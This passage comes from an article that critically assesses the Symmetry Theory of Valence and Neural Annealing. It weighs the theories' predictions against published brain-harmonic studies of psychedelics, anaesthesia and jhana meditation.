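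The algorithm also doesn't give a single number for pleasantness. The state in the example scores 0.6 for both consonance and dissonance, and it isn't clear whether that should feel neutral or intensely mixed. Gómez Emilsson accepts that states can be mixed, but gives no formula for combining the parts into an overall feeling.

### Frequency in space and in time

Beating happens over time, but a connectome harmonic's frequency describes how finely its pattern divides the cortex. Two harmonics with similarly fine patterns won't beat unless they also oscillate at similar rates. Qualia Computing proposes comparing harmonics by both spatial and temporal frequency, but doesn't explain how to obtain the temporal frequency.

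An ordinary fMRI scan can't measure the frequencies in the example (10, 11 and 20 Hz), so researchers would have to assume them. Scanners typically take an image about every two seconds, which is too slow to reveal any oscillation faster than one cycle every four seconds. The blood-oxygen signal also takes several seconds to respond to a burst of activity.

Atasoy's theory gives a reason to think the two kinds of frequency go together. It treats the harmonics as standing waves, which form as neurons excite and inhibit one another across the connectome. In a vibrating object, the shape of a standing wave determines how fast it oscillates. For example, a guitar string that vibrates in more arches also vibrates faster. For an ideal wave, the rate is proportional to √λ, where λ is the harmonic's eigenvalue. In the three-point brain, the harmonics with λ = 1 and λ = 2 would then oscillate at rates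 in the ratio 1 to 1.41.

If the cortex behaved like that, anatomy alone would determine which pairs of harmonics are dissonant, and only their power would change with mood. Under Rule A, any two harmonics whose eigenvalues differed by less than 44% would be dissonant, because 1.2² = 1.44. But the cortex isn't an ideal string. Signals take time to travel along fibres, and local circuits have their own rhythms, so one spatial pattern could oscillate at several rates. The square-root rule also gives only frequency ratios, so finding the rates in hertz would require a recording that tracks both the pattern and its timing.

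### What CDNS predicts

Gómez Emilsson made definite predictions despite these gaps. SSRIs are the most common type of antidepressant, and dysphoria covers pain, suffering and other negative feelings.

| Drug or feeling | Consonance | Dissonance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychedelics | High at all frequencies | High at all frequencies | Low at all frequencies |
| MDMA | High at high frequencies | Low at all frequencies | Low at all frequencies |
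| SSRIs | Reduced at all frequencies | Reduced at all frequencies | Increased at some or all frequencies |
| Opioids, at euphoric doses | Increased at low frequencies | Reduced, especially at high frequencies | Slightly increased |
| Stimulants | Increased at medium and high frequencies | Little changed | Reduced, especially at high frequencies |
| Euphoria | Rises with the feeling | – | – |
| Dysphoria | – | Rises with the feeling | – |
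| Flat affect | – | – | Rises with the feeling |

The prediction for SSRIs also covers ibuprofen, aspirin and paracetamol, which Gómez Emilsson groups with them as drugs that blunt emotion.

Some of these predictions would be much better tests than others. Doubling the power of every harmonic doubles both consonance and dissonance, whatever the width of the critical band. A drug that strengthens all the harmonics would therefore produce most of the result predicted for psychedelics even if STV were false, and Gómez Emilsson already counted that strengthening as a "retrodiction" because Atasoy had reported it. For the same reason, euphoria might correlate with consonance, and dysphoria with dissonance, just because intense feelings come with more activity. MDMA and opioids are harder tests, since they should produce high consonance and low dissonance.

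The most demanding prediction is that, across the whole range of emotions, those that feel alike should have similar signatures. To test this, people in a scanner would report how they felt, and researchers would calculate how far apart the signatures of those moments were. The consonance spectrum should be best at distinguishing pleasant emotions from one another, and the dissonance spectrum at distinguishing unpleasant ones. This would test the detailed shape of the spectra as well as their totals.

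Gómez Emilsson returned to the method in a December 2020 talk, *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*. Most of the drug predictions remained, but the institute had not yet resolved the algorithm, though it hoped to soon. Gómez Emilsson said that a successful CDNS test would validate STV, while a failed one would not invalidate it, because symmetry could show up in many other ways. But if a success would count strongly for STV, a failure should count against it at least a little.

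### Why should dissonance hurt?

In 2021 Johnson posted an introduction to STV on an online forum, claiming that dissonance in the brain always means suffering and suffering always means dissonance. Readers challenged this at length, and Johnson responded by distinguishing STV itself, which is the exact claim, from the measures of consonance, dissonance and noise, which he doesn't expect to be exactly true. The distinction is sensible, but it means that "always" no longer applies to the only part of the theory that anyone could currently measure.

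The most persistent critic, who worked in brain-imaging labs, asked why it should hurt if a region that recognizes words and a region that recognizes faces fire out of step. Johnson answered that dissonance requires frequencies that interact strongly and share no simple pattern, like C and C sharp on a piano. Firing out of step isn't dissonance, because two regions can run at unrelated rhythms without affecting each other. The critic thought it was a mistake to treat the brain as a musical instrument at all.

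Johnson's answer is coherent, but the 2017 algorithm has no category for rhythms that don't interact, so it would count many of them as consonant. It also doesn't explain why dissonance should feel bad. Johnson compared this to asking why gravity exists, and said that physicists had often found true laws by looking for symmetry. Johnson conceded that the step from symmetry to pleasure was a huge jump that didn't follow from the other premises. It was an educated guess after about seven years of thought. Physicists accept brute facts when the resulting equations predict measurements, and a guess about valence has to meet the same standard.

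The same critic argued that asynchrony is useful because it helps the brain keep similar memories apart. This challenges STV because people store distinct memories all day without discomfort. The usefulness of asynchrony doesn't refute STV by itself, since pain is useful too. Johnson speculated that some memories might be dissonant with each other, but admitted that this was vague. The earlier distinction between unrelated and clashing rhythms answers the objection better.

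Another reader objected that highly synchronous states carry little information, so they would be a poor way for a brain to encode how good things are. QRI accepts that they carry little information. In the 2020 talk, Gómez Emilsson predicted that the most blissful states contain almost no information, that pure noise feels neutral, and that some of the worst states are nearly symmetrical with a few jarring flaws. On this view symmetry isn't a code for pleasure that the brain has to read, so the objection doesn't apply. But many ordinary pleasures, such as a good novel or a conversation with an old friend, are rich in detail. QRI would have to show that people enjoy these because of some simple pattern underneath the detail.

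Seizures are a natural test because they involve large groups of neurons firing together. They can be blissful or terrifying. The reader who raised the objection about information said this depends on where in the brain they occur, not on their harmonics. Gómez Emilsson thinks synchrony isn't enough to make a state pleasant. If half the brain were locked to one frequency and half to a slightly different one, average synchrony would be high, but dissonance might be at its worst. Both views could be right, because a seizure's location could affect which harmonics it excites. To support STV, the harmonics would have to predict how a seizure feels better than its location does.

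A separate critic pointed out that structures deep below the cortex, such as the parabrachial nucleus, play a part in suffering. Atasoy's mesh covers only the surface of the cortex, so CDNS could register these structures only through their effects there. QRI does account for pleasure centres, which it describes as tuning knobs that help the whole brain synchronize. Gómez Emilsson draws the testable conclusion that stimulating a pleasure centre while preventing large-scale harmony should produce no pleasure, and that producing the harmony without the pleasure centre should still feel good.

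Critics also noted that people often prefer complex, irregular things to perfectly symmetrical ones. Johnson replied that STV concerns symmetry in the brain, which soon tunes out perfectly regular stimuli, so somewhat irregular music might produce more harmony there. However, according to Qualia Research Institute's *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, applications of the theory usually assume that symmetry in music carries over to the experience. If irregular music can also produce symmetry in the brain, people's enjoyment of consonant chords is only weak evidence for STV.

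The brain-imaging critic also asked why QRI didn't use electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp and costs far less than fMRI. Johnson said that the analysis requires knowing where in the brain each signal comes from, and that EEG can't yet locate signals precisely enough to recover the harmonics. He hoped someone would find a way around this. Unlike fMRI, EEG is fast enough to follow a 10 Hz rhythm cycle by cycle. The algorithm needs both the patterns and their timing, and each method records only one of them well.

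## Do brain-imaging results support either proposal?

The critic who asked about EEG also proposed a simple test of CDNS. Researchers would scan people with fMRI while they did things that made them suffer or feel at peace, and check whether the signature changed. Johnson replied that QRI was already analysing two sets of scans, one of people on MDMA and the other of meditators in jhana, a sequence of eight deep states of absorption that begins with bliss. He called the first results fairly promising and hoped to have a paper under review within six months.

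That was in 2021, and neither QRI nor its collaborators appear to have published a test of CDNS by December 2026. According to Johnson, QRI had had the software to run a full harmonic analysis in-house since 2020. QRI's *A Review of 2024 and Plans for 2025* lists five papers that were published, forthcoming or under review, on subjects such as abstract objects, cluster headaches and simulations of states in which experience has no content. None of them compares brain harmonics with how people feel.

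The institute has since moved on to a model based on coupling kernels, which are rules for how strongly oscillators at different distances pull one another into or out of step. Qualia Computing's *QRI Research Revealed* (2025) announced solid preliminary results for this model and promised peer-reviewed papers in 2026. QRI's *From Neural Activity to Field Topology* acknowledges that validating the ideas will still take a lot of work. Evidence for coupling kernels wouldn't be evidence for CDNS, which calculates something different.

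Johnson left QRI, and the organization had only two full-time employees in 2024, so the analysis may have gone unpublished for reasons unrelated to its results. Still, people usually publish promising results, so five years without publication is a reason to be somewhat less confident that further analysis supported the early data.

A reader of the 2021 thread asked for forecasts on whether any neuroscience paper by Johnson or Gómez Emilsson would pass 100 citations by the end of 2026. Johnson thought it was possible. It now looks very unlikely, since QRI could point to "at least three" academic papers that cited its work in 2024. The low count suggests that few outside researchers have taken up the theory, though it doesn't show whether the theory is true.

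Gómez Emilsson cited one existing study as evidence, Paul Dennison's 2019 EEG study of jhana. Some of the meditators' brain waves resembled those of a seizure, but Gómez Emilsson saw a harmonic structure in them that ordinary seizures lack, and took this as a clue to why jhana feels so good. He interpreted the pattern after seeing the data, which is much weaker evidence than a consonance score calculated before looking at the ratings.

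### Harmonics under drugs and anaesthesia

Other researchers have published several studies of brain harmonics, mostly to learn about consciousness rather than pleasure. In the 2017 LSD study, Atasoy and colleagues injected 12 healthy volunteers with 75 micrograms of LSD on one day and salt water on another, two weeks apart. Total harmonic energy rose on LSD, with its most common value about 4% higher than on placebo (1,203 against 1,156). The coarsest 200 of the 18,715 harmonics lost energy, while the finer ones gained it.

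Vohryzek, Luppi and colleagues found the same shift with DMT, a psychedelic that lasts only about eight minutes when injected (*N,N-dimethyltryptamine effects on connectome harmonics, subjective experience and comparative psychedelic experiences*, 2025). They recruited 25 people and analysed data from 17, because some dropped out and others moved too much in the scanner. Luppi, Vohryzek and colleagues had earlier extended the method to ketamine, to the anaesthetic propofol and to patients whose consciousness was impaired by brain injury (*Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness*, 2023).

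| State | People | Coarse harmonics | Fine harmonics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | 12 | Less energy | More energy |
| DMT | 17 | Less energy | More energy |
| Ketamine | 20 | Less energy | More energy |
| Moderate propofol anaesthesia | 15 | More energy | Less energy |
| Impaired consciousness after brain injury | 22 | More energy | Less energy |

These results fit part of Neural Annealing. Ketamine acts mainly on a different receptor from LSD and DMT, so the shared pattern suggests that different triggers can lead to a similar state, as Johnson supposes. Propofol strengthens inhibition throughout the brain, and Johnson holds that inhibition normally keeps the brain in low-energy states.

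The pattern seems to track how far a person's consciousness is from anaesthesia, not how good the person feels. A blissful LSD trip and a terrifying one could both fall at the psychedelic end. Similarly, among the 22 patients, the harmonics helped to distinguish the 8 who could respond to instructions by changing their brain activity from the 14 who couldn't. That distinction is useful to a doctor, but it doesn't indicate whether a patient is in pain.

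### Links with what people felt

The volunteers on LSD also rated their experience after each scan. Atasoy and colleagues compared these ratings with each person's change in energy across two scans.

| Rating | Harmonics | Correlation with the fall in energy |
|---|---|---|
| Ego dissolution (a fading sense of self) | Coarsest 200 | 0.55 |
| Emotional arousal | Coarsest 200 | 0.61 |
| Positive mood | Coarsest 1,100 | 0.46 |

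Only the last row concerns valence. The arousal question measured how emotional people felt, regardless of whether the emotions were good or bad. The energy of the coarsest 200 harmonics did not by itself correlate significantly with positive mood.

The mood result is also hard to interpret. Atasoy and colleagues subtracted energy on LSD from energy on placebo, so a positive correlation means that mood was better in people whose energy fell more or rose less. Yet they conclude that positive mood requires *increased* activity in harmonics 201 to 1,100. The correlation they report doesn't show this and, if anything, suggests the opposite.

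The correlation of 0.46 is also imprecise. Twelve people with two scans each give 24 data points, and even if these are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.73. No single harmonic correlated significantly with any rating once the researchers corrected for testing all 18,715.

The DMT study measured feelings more often. In a second session, volunteers rated the intensity of the experience every minute, and 14 of them kept still enough for Vohryzek and colleagues to compare the ratings with the scans over time. Repertoire entropy, which is higher when activity spreads more evenly across the harmonics, correlated significantly with intensity in seven of the 14, and the shift from coarse to fine harmonics did so in five. On average, both correlations were reliably above zero.

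That result is weaker than it sounds, because DMT makes intensity rise and fall within minutes, and almost anything else the drug affects will follow the same pattern. Blood pressure, for example, might also track intensity. Comparing different people avoids this problem, but those who rated their experience as richer did not have significantly higher repertoire entropy. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. An earlier DMT study had found such a link using the complexity of EEG signals.

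None of these studies calculated consonance or dissonance. Researchers could try, using the raw LSD, psilocybin and DMT scans that Vohryzek and colleagues offer on request, but would first have to choose a critical band and assign each harmonic a frequency in time. They would also need ratings of pleasantness, because an intense experience can be pleasant or unpleasant.

### How the predictions have fared

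On LSD, total energy rises and a wider range of harmonics becomes active, as one would expect from Neural Annealing. Other models of psychedelics also predict the wider range.

Johnson's more distinctive prediction was that low-frequency harmonics would gain substantial energy during therapeutic psychedelic use. They lost energy on both LSD and DMT. On LSD their share of the total energy also fell, so the LSD result goes against the prediction whether Johnson meant the amount of energy or the share.

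Johnson could reply that his example was MDMA given to patients in therapy, whereas these were healthy volunteers given LSD in a scanner. He could also say that the energy might return to the coarse harmonics later, as the person integrates the experience. Both replies are reasonable, but the theory did not explain beforehand why coarse harmonics should gain energy on MDMA in a clinic and lose it on LSD in a laboratory.

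The arousal result is also a problem, because Johnson expected strong emotions to add energy to the coarse harmonics. In the LSD study, the people who felt most emotional had lost the most energy in those harmonics. This could be specific to LSD, and a study of anger or grief in sober people would be a better test.

Johnson also proposed that music lets energy build up in the harmonics. Atasoy and colleagues scanned their volunteers before, during and after music, and found no significant difference in the distribution of total energy between these scans, either on LSD or on placebo. On LSD, music did change which mid-range harmonics were active together. With only 12 people, a small build-up could have gone undetected, but on this evidence music doesn't add much energy to the harmonics.

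One CDNS prediction can be partly checked without running the algorithm. Gómez Emilsson predicted that psychedelics would produce high consonance and high dissonance at all frequencies. On LSD, the coarse harmonics lost a little power as well as energy, so the total that the algorithm divides between consonance and dissonance should shrink for pairs of coarse harmonics. If it does, consonance and dissonance can't both rise for those pairs. If "high" means higher than on placebo, and "frequency" means fineness of pattern, the prediction looks wrong for coarse harmonics but could still be right for fine ones.

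### MDMA and meditation

Nobody seems to have published a harmonic analysis of MDMA. Ordinary connectivity studies, which measure how brain regions are active together, offer a little evidence. *Alterations in brain network connectivity and subjective experience induced by psychedelics* lists a small trial in people with PTSD in which MDMA strengthened the connection between the amygdala and the hippocampus, two regions important for fear and memory. That fits Johnson's idea that therapy restores communication between parts of the brain, but it could also fit many other theories. In healthy volunteers, two connectivity changes tended to go with intense and positive effects, but neither correlation was significant.

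LSD is probably a poor stand-in for MDMA. In *Psychedelics Distinctly Alter Brain Entropy and Complexity Compared to Psychostimulants*, Larsen, McCulloch and colleagues (2026) pooled three placebo-controlled trials with 79 people and found that LSD, psilocybin and mescaline affect brain entropy and complexity differently from MDMA and amphetamine. If entropy is a sign of heating, MDMA may heat the brain less than psychedelics do, or in a different way. This fits poorly with a theory that treats MDMA therapy as a leading example of annealing.

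In a study QRI had no part in, *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 expert meditators as they moved through the eight jhanas. The meditators had practised for about 20,500 hours on average. For comparison, they also counted down from 10,000 in fives and recalled the past week. Harmonic power was lower in jhana than during these tasks. Harmonic energy was also lower, except in the first two jhanas, where it didn't differ significantly. Both fell until about the fifth jhana and then partly recovered.

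In Johnson's account, meditation fills the harmonics with energy, so this result is close to the opposite of what one would expect. However, Yang and colleagues analysed only 200 fairly coarse patterns. LSD also lowered energy in the coarser patterns, and jhana might raise it in finer ones that the study left out. Their earlier study of a single meditator found higher energy in some jhanas, so the question isn't settled.

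Average power and energy were also unrelated to the meditators' ratings of bliss, contentment and equanimity. This doesn't refute CDNS, which concerns the relations among harmonics, not their total strength. It makes these scans a particularly good place to test CDNS, because a clear correlation between consonance and bliss would be hard to attribute to overall activity.

### Does the wiring matter?

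Yang and colleagues used geometric modes instead of connectome harmonics. Geometric modes depend on the shape of the cortex and ignore the long fibres that link distant regions. The choice reflects a dispute that began in 2023, when James Pang and colleagues argued in *Geometric constraints on human brain function* that the brain's shape is a key influence on its activity. Other researchers published objections, and Pang's group replied.

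Vohryzek and colleagues accept that geometry matters, but argue that representing brain states accurately also requires the rare long-range connections. Vohryzek had defended this view in a separate 2025 paper in *PNAS*. In the DMT study, they tested whether any set of patterns would give the same results. They rewired the connectome at random, keeping the number of connections at each point the same, and calculated new harmonics. With these harmonics, the loss of low-frequency energy disappeared, and DMT no longer resembled ketamine in the expected way. The original results held when they replaced the ten-person connectome with one based on 985 people.

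The random rewiring shows that the brain's real structure matters, but it can't settle the dispute with Pang. Shuffling every connection destroys the links between neighbouring points as well as the long fibres, so it scrambles the geometry too. A better control would keep the local links and shuffle only the long ones.

Neural Annealing could still hold under either outcome, since a brain can resonate in shapes set by its folds as well as by its wiring. The outcome matters more for CDNS, because changing the set of patterns changes their number, their power and presumably their frequencies, and so which pairs count as dissonant. The same scan could be scored as happy with one set and miserable with the other. Some researchers use a third set, which they derive from patterns of correlated activity. *Quantifying Bliss* specifies connectome harmonics, but STV doesn't explain why those patterns,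 rather than the others, should determine how an experience feels.

### Do beliefs relax, and do the changes last?

Tests of REBUS are also relevant to Neural Annealing, because in both models high-level expectations loosen in intense states. Several findings fit this idea. *The flattening of spacetime hierarchy of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine brain state* describes a flatter hierarchy of brain activity on DMT. Yang and colleagues found that jhana reduced the usual contrast between sensory regions and those that handle abstract thought. *Multimodal neurophenomenology of advanced concentration absorption meditation* (2025), a detailed case study, concludes that close attention to sensation disrupts high-level brain systems.

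Unlike the harmonic results, this agrees with Johnson's account of how meditation works. But a flatter hierarchy in a scan doesn't establish that a belief has weakened. Someone's brain regions could become more alike while they remained just as convinced that they were worthless.

In a small study, Richard Zeifman and colleagues directly asked 11 healthy people how confident they were in various personal beliefs. The participants took 1 mg of psilocybin, which has almost no effect, and 25 mg four weeks later. Their confidence in negative beliefs about themselves fell after the larger dose but not the smaller one. It tended to fall more in people with higher EEG entropy during the session, and the drop was correlated with improved well-being four weeks later.

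Both REBUS and Neural Annealing predict this sequence, but 11 people is a very small sample. It is also easy to tell 25 mg of psilocybin from 1 mg, so participants who expected to feel better about themselves may have reported that they did. The finding also concerned negative beliefs in particular, whereas a general relaxation of beliefs should loosen flattering ones too, unless people hold those less rigidly to begin with.

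PsiConnect, a larger and more recent study, scanned 62 people on psilocybin in several settings. Monash University's *World’s largest study on psychedelic psilocybin finds organisation hidden in the chaos* reports that the drug reorganized brain activity into structured patterns that depended on what people were doing and experiencing. This suggests that the brain does not simply become disordered. Atasoy and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from LSD, because more of the harmonics rose and fell together than pure randomness would produce. These findings are compatible with Johnson's search phase, which is only partly random. The influence of the setting is also consistent with the view that context affects what a person anneals to, although PsiConnect's result concerns activity during the trip, not the patterns that remain afterwards.

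Annealing differs from heating alone in that it leaves a lasting change. In 2024 Joshua Siegel and colleagues reported repeated scans of seven people before, during and after psilocybin. Most of the disruption from the drug disappeared quickly, but the connection between the front of the hippocampus and the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves, stayed weaker for weeks. The stimulant methylphenidate did not cause comparable disruption. The study shows that some effects can outlast the drug, but the weaker connection could be a new pattern or, just as easily, an old one that has loosened and not yet set again.

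Researchers still have to connect what happens during a trip with what improves afterwards. Domínguez (2026), a psychologist who heads the Spanish Society for Psychedelic Medicine, called this one of the field's major challenges in a comment on a psilocybin study that attempted it. Testing Neural Annealing is harder still, because it also requires evidence about the period in between. A suitable study would scan people as the drug wears off, record their mood and surroundings then, and use these data to predict which patterns would remain a month later.
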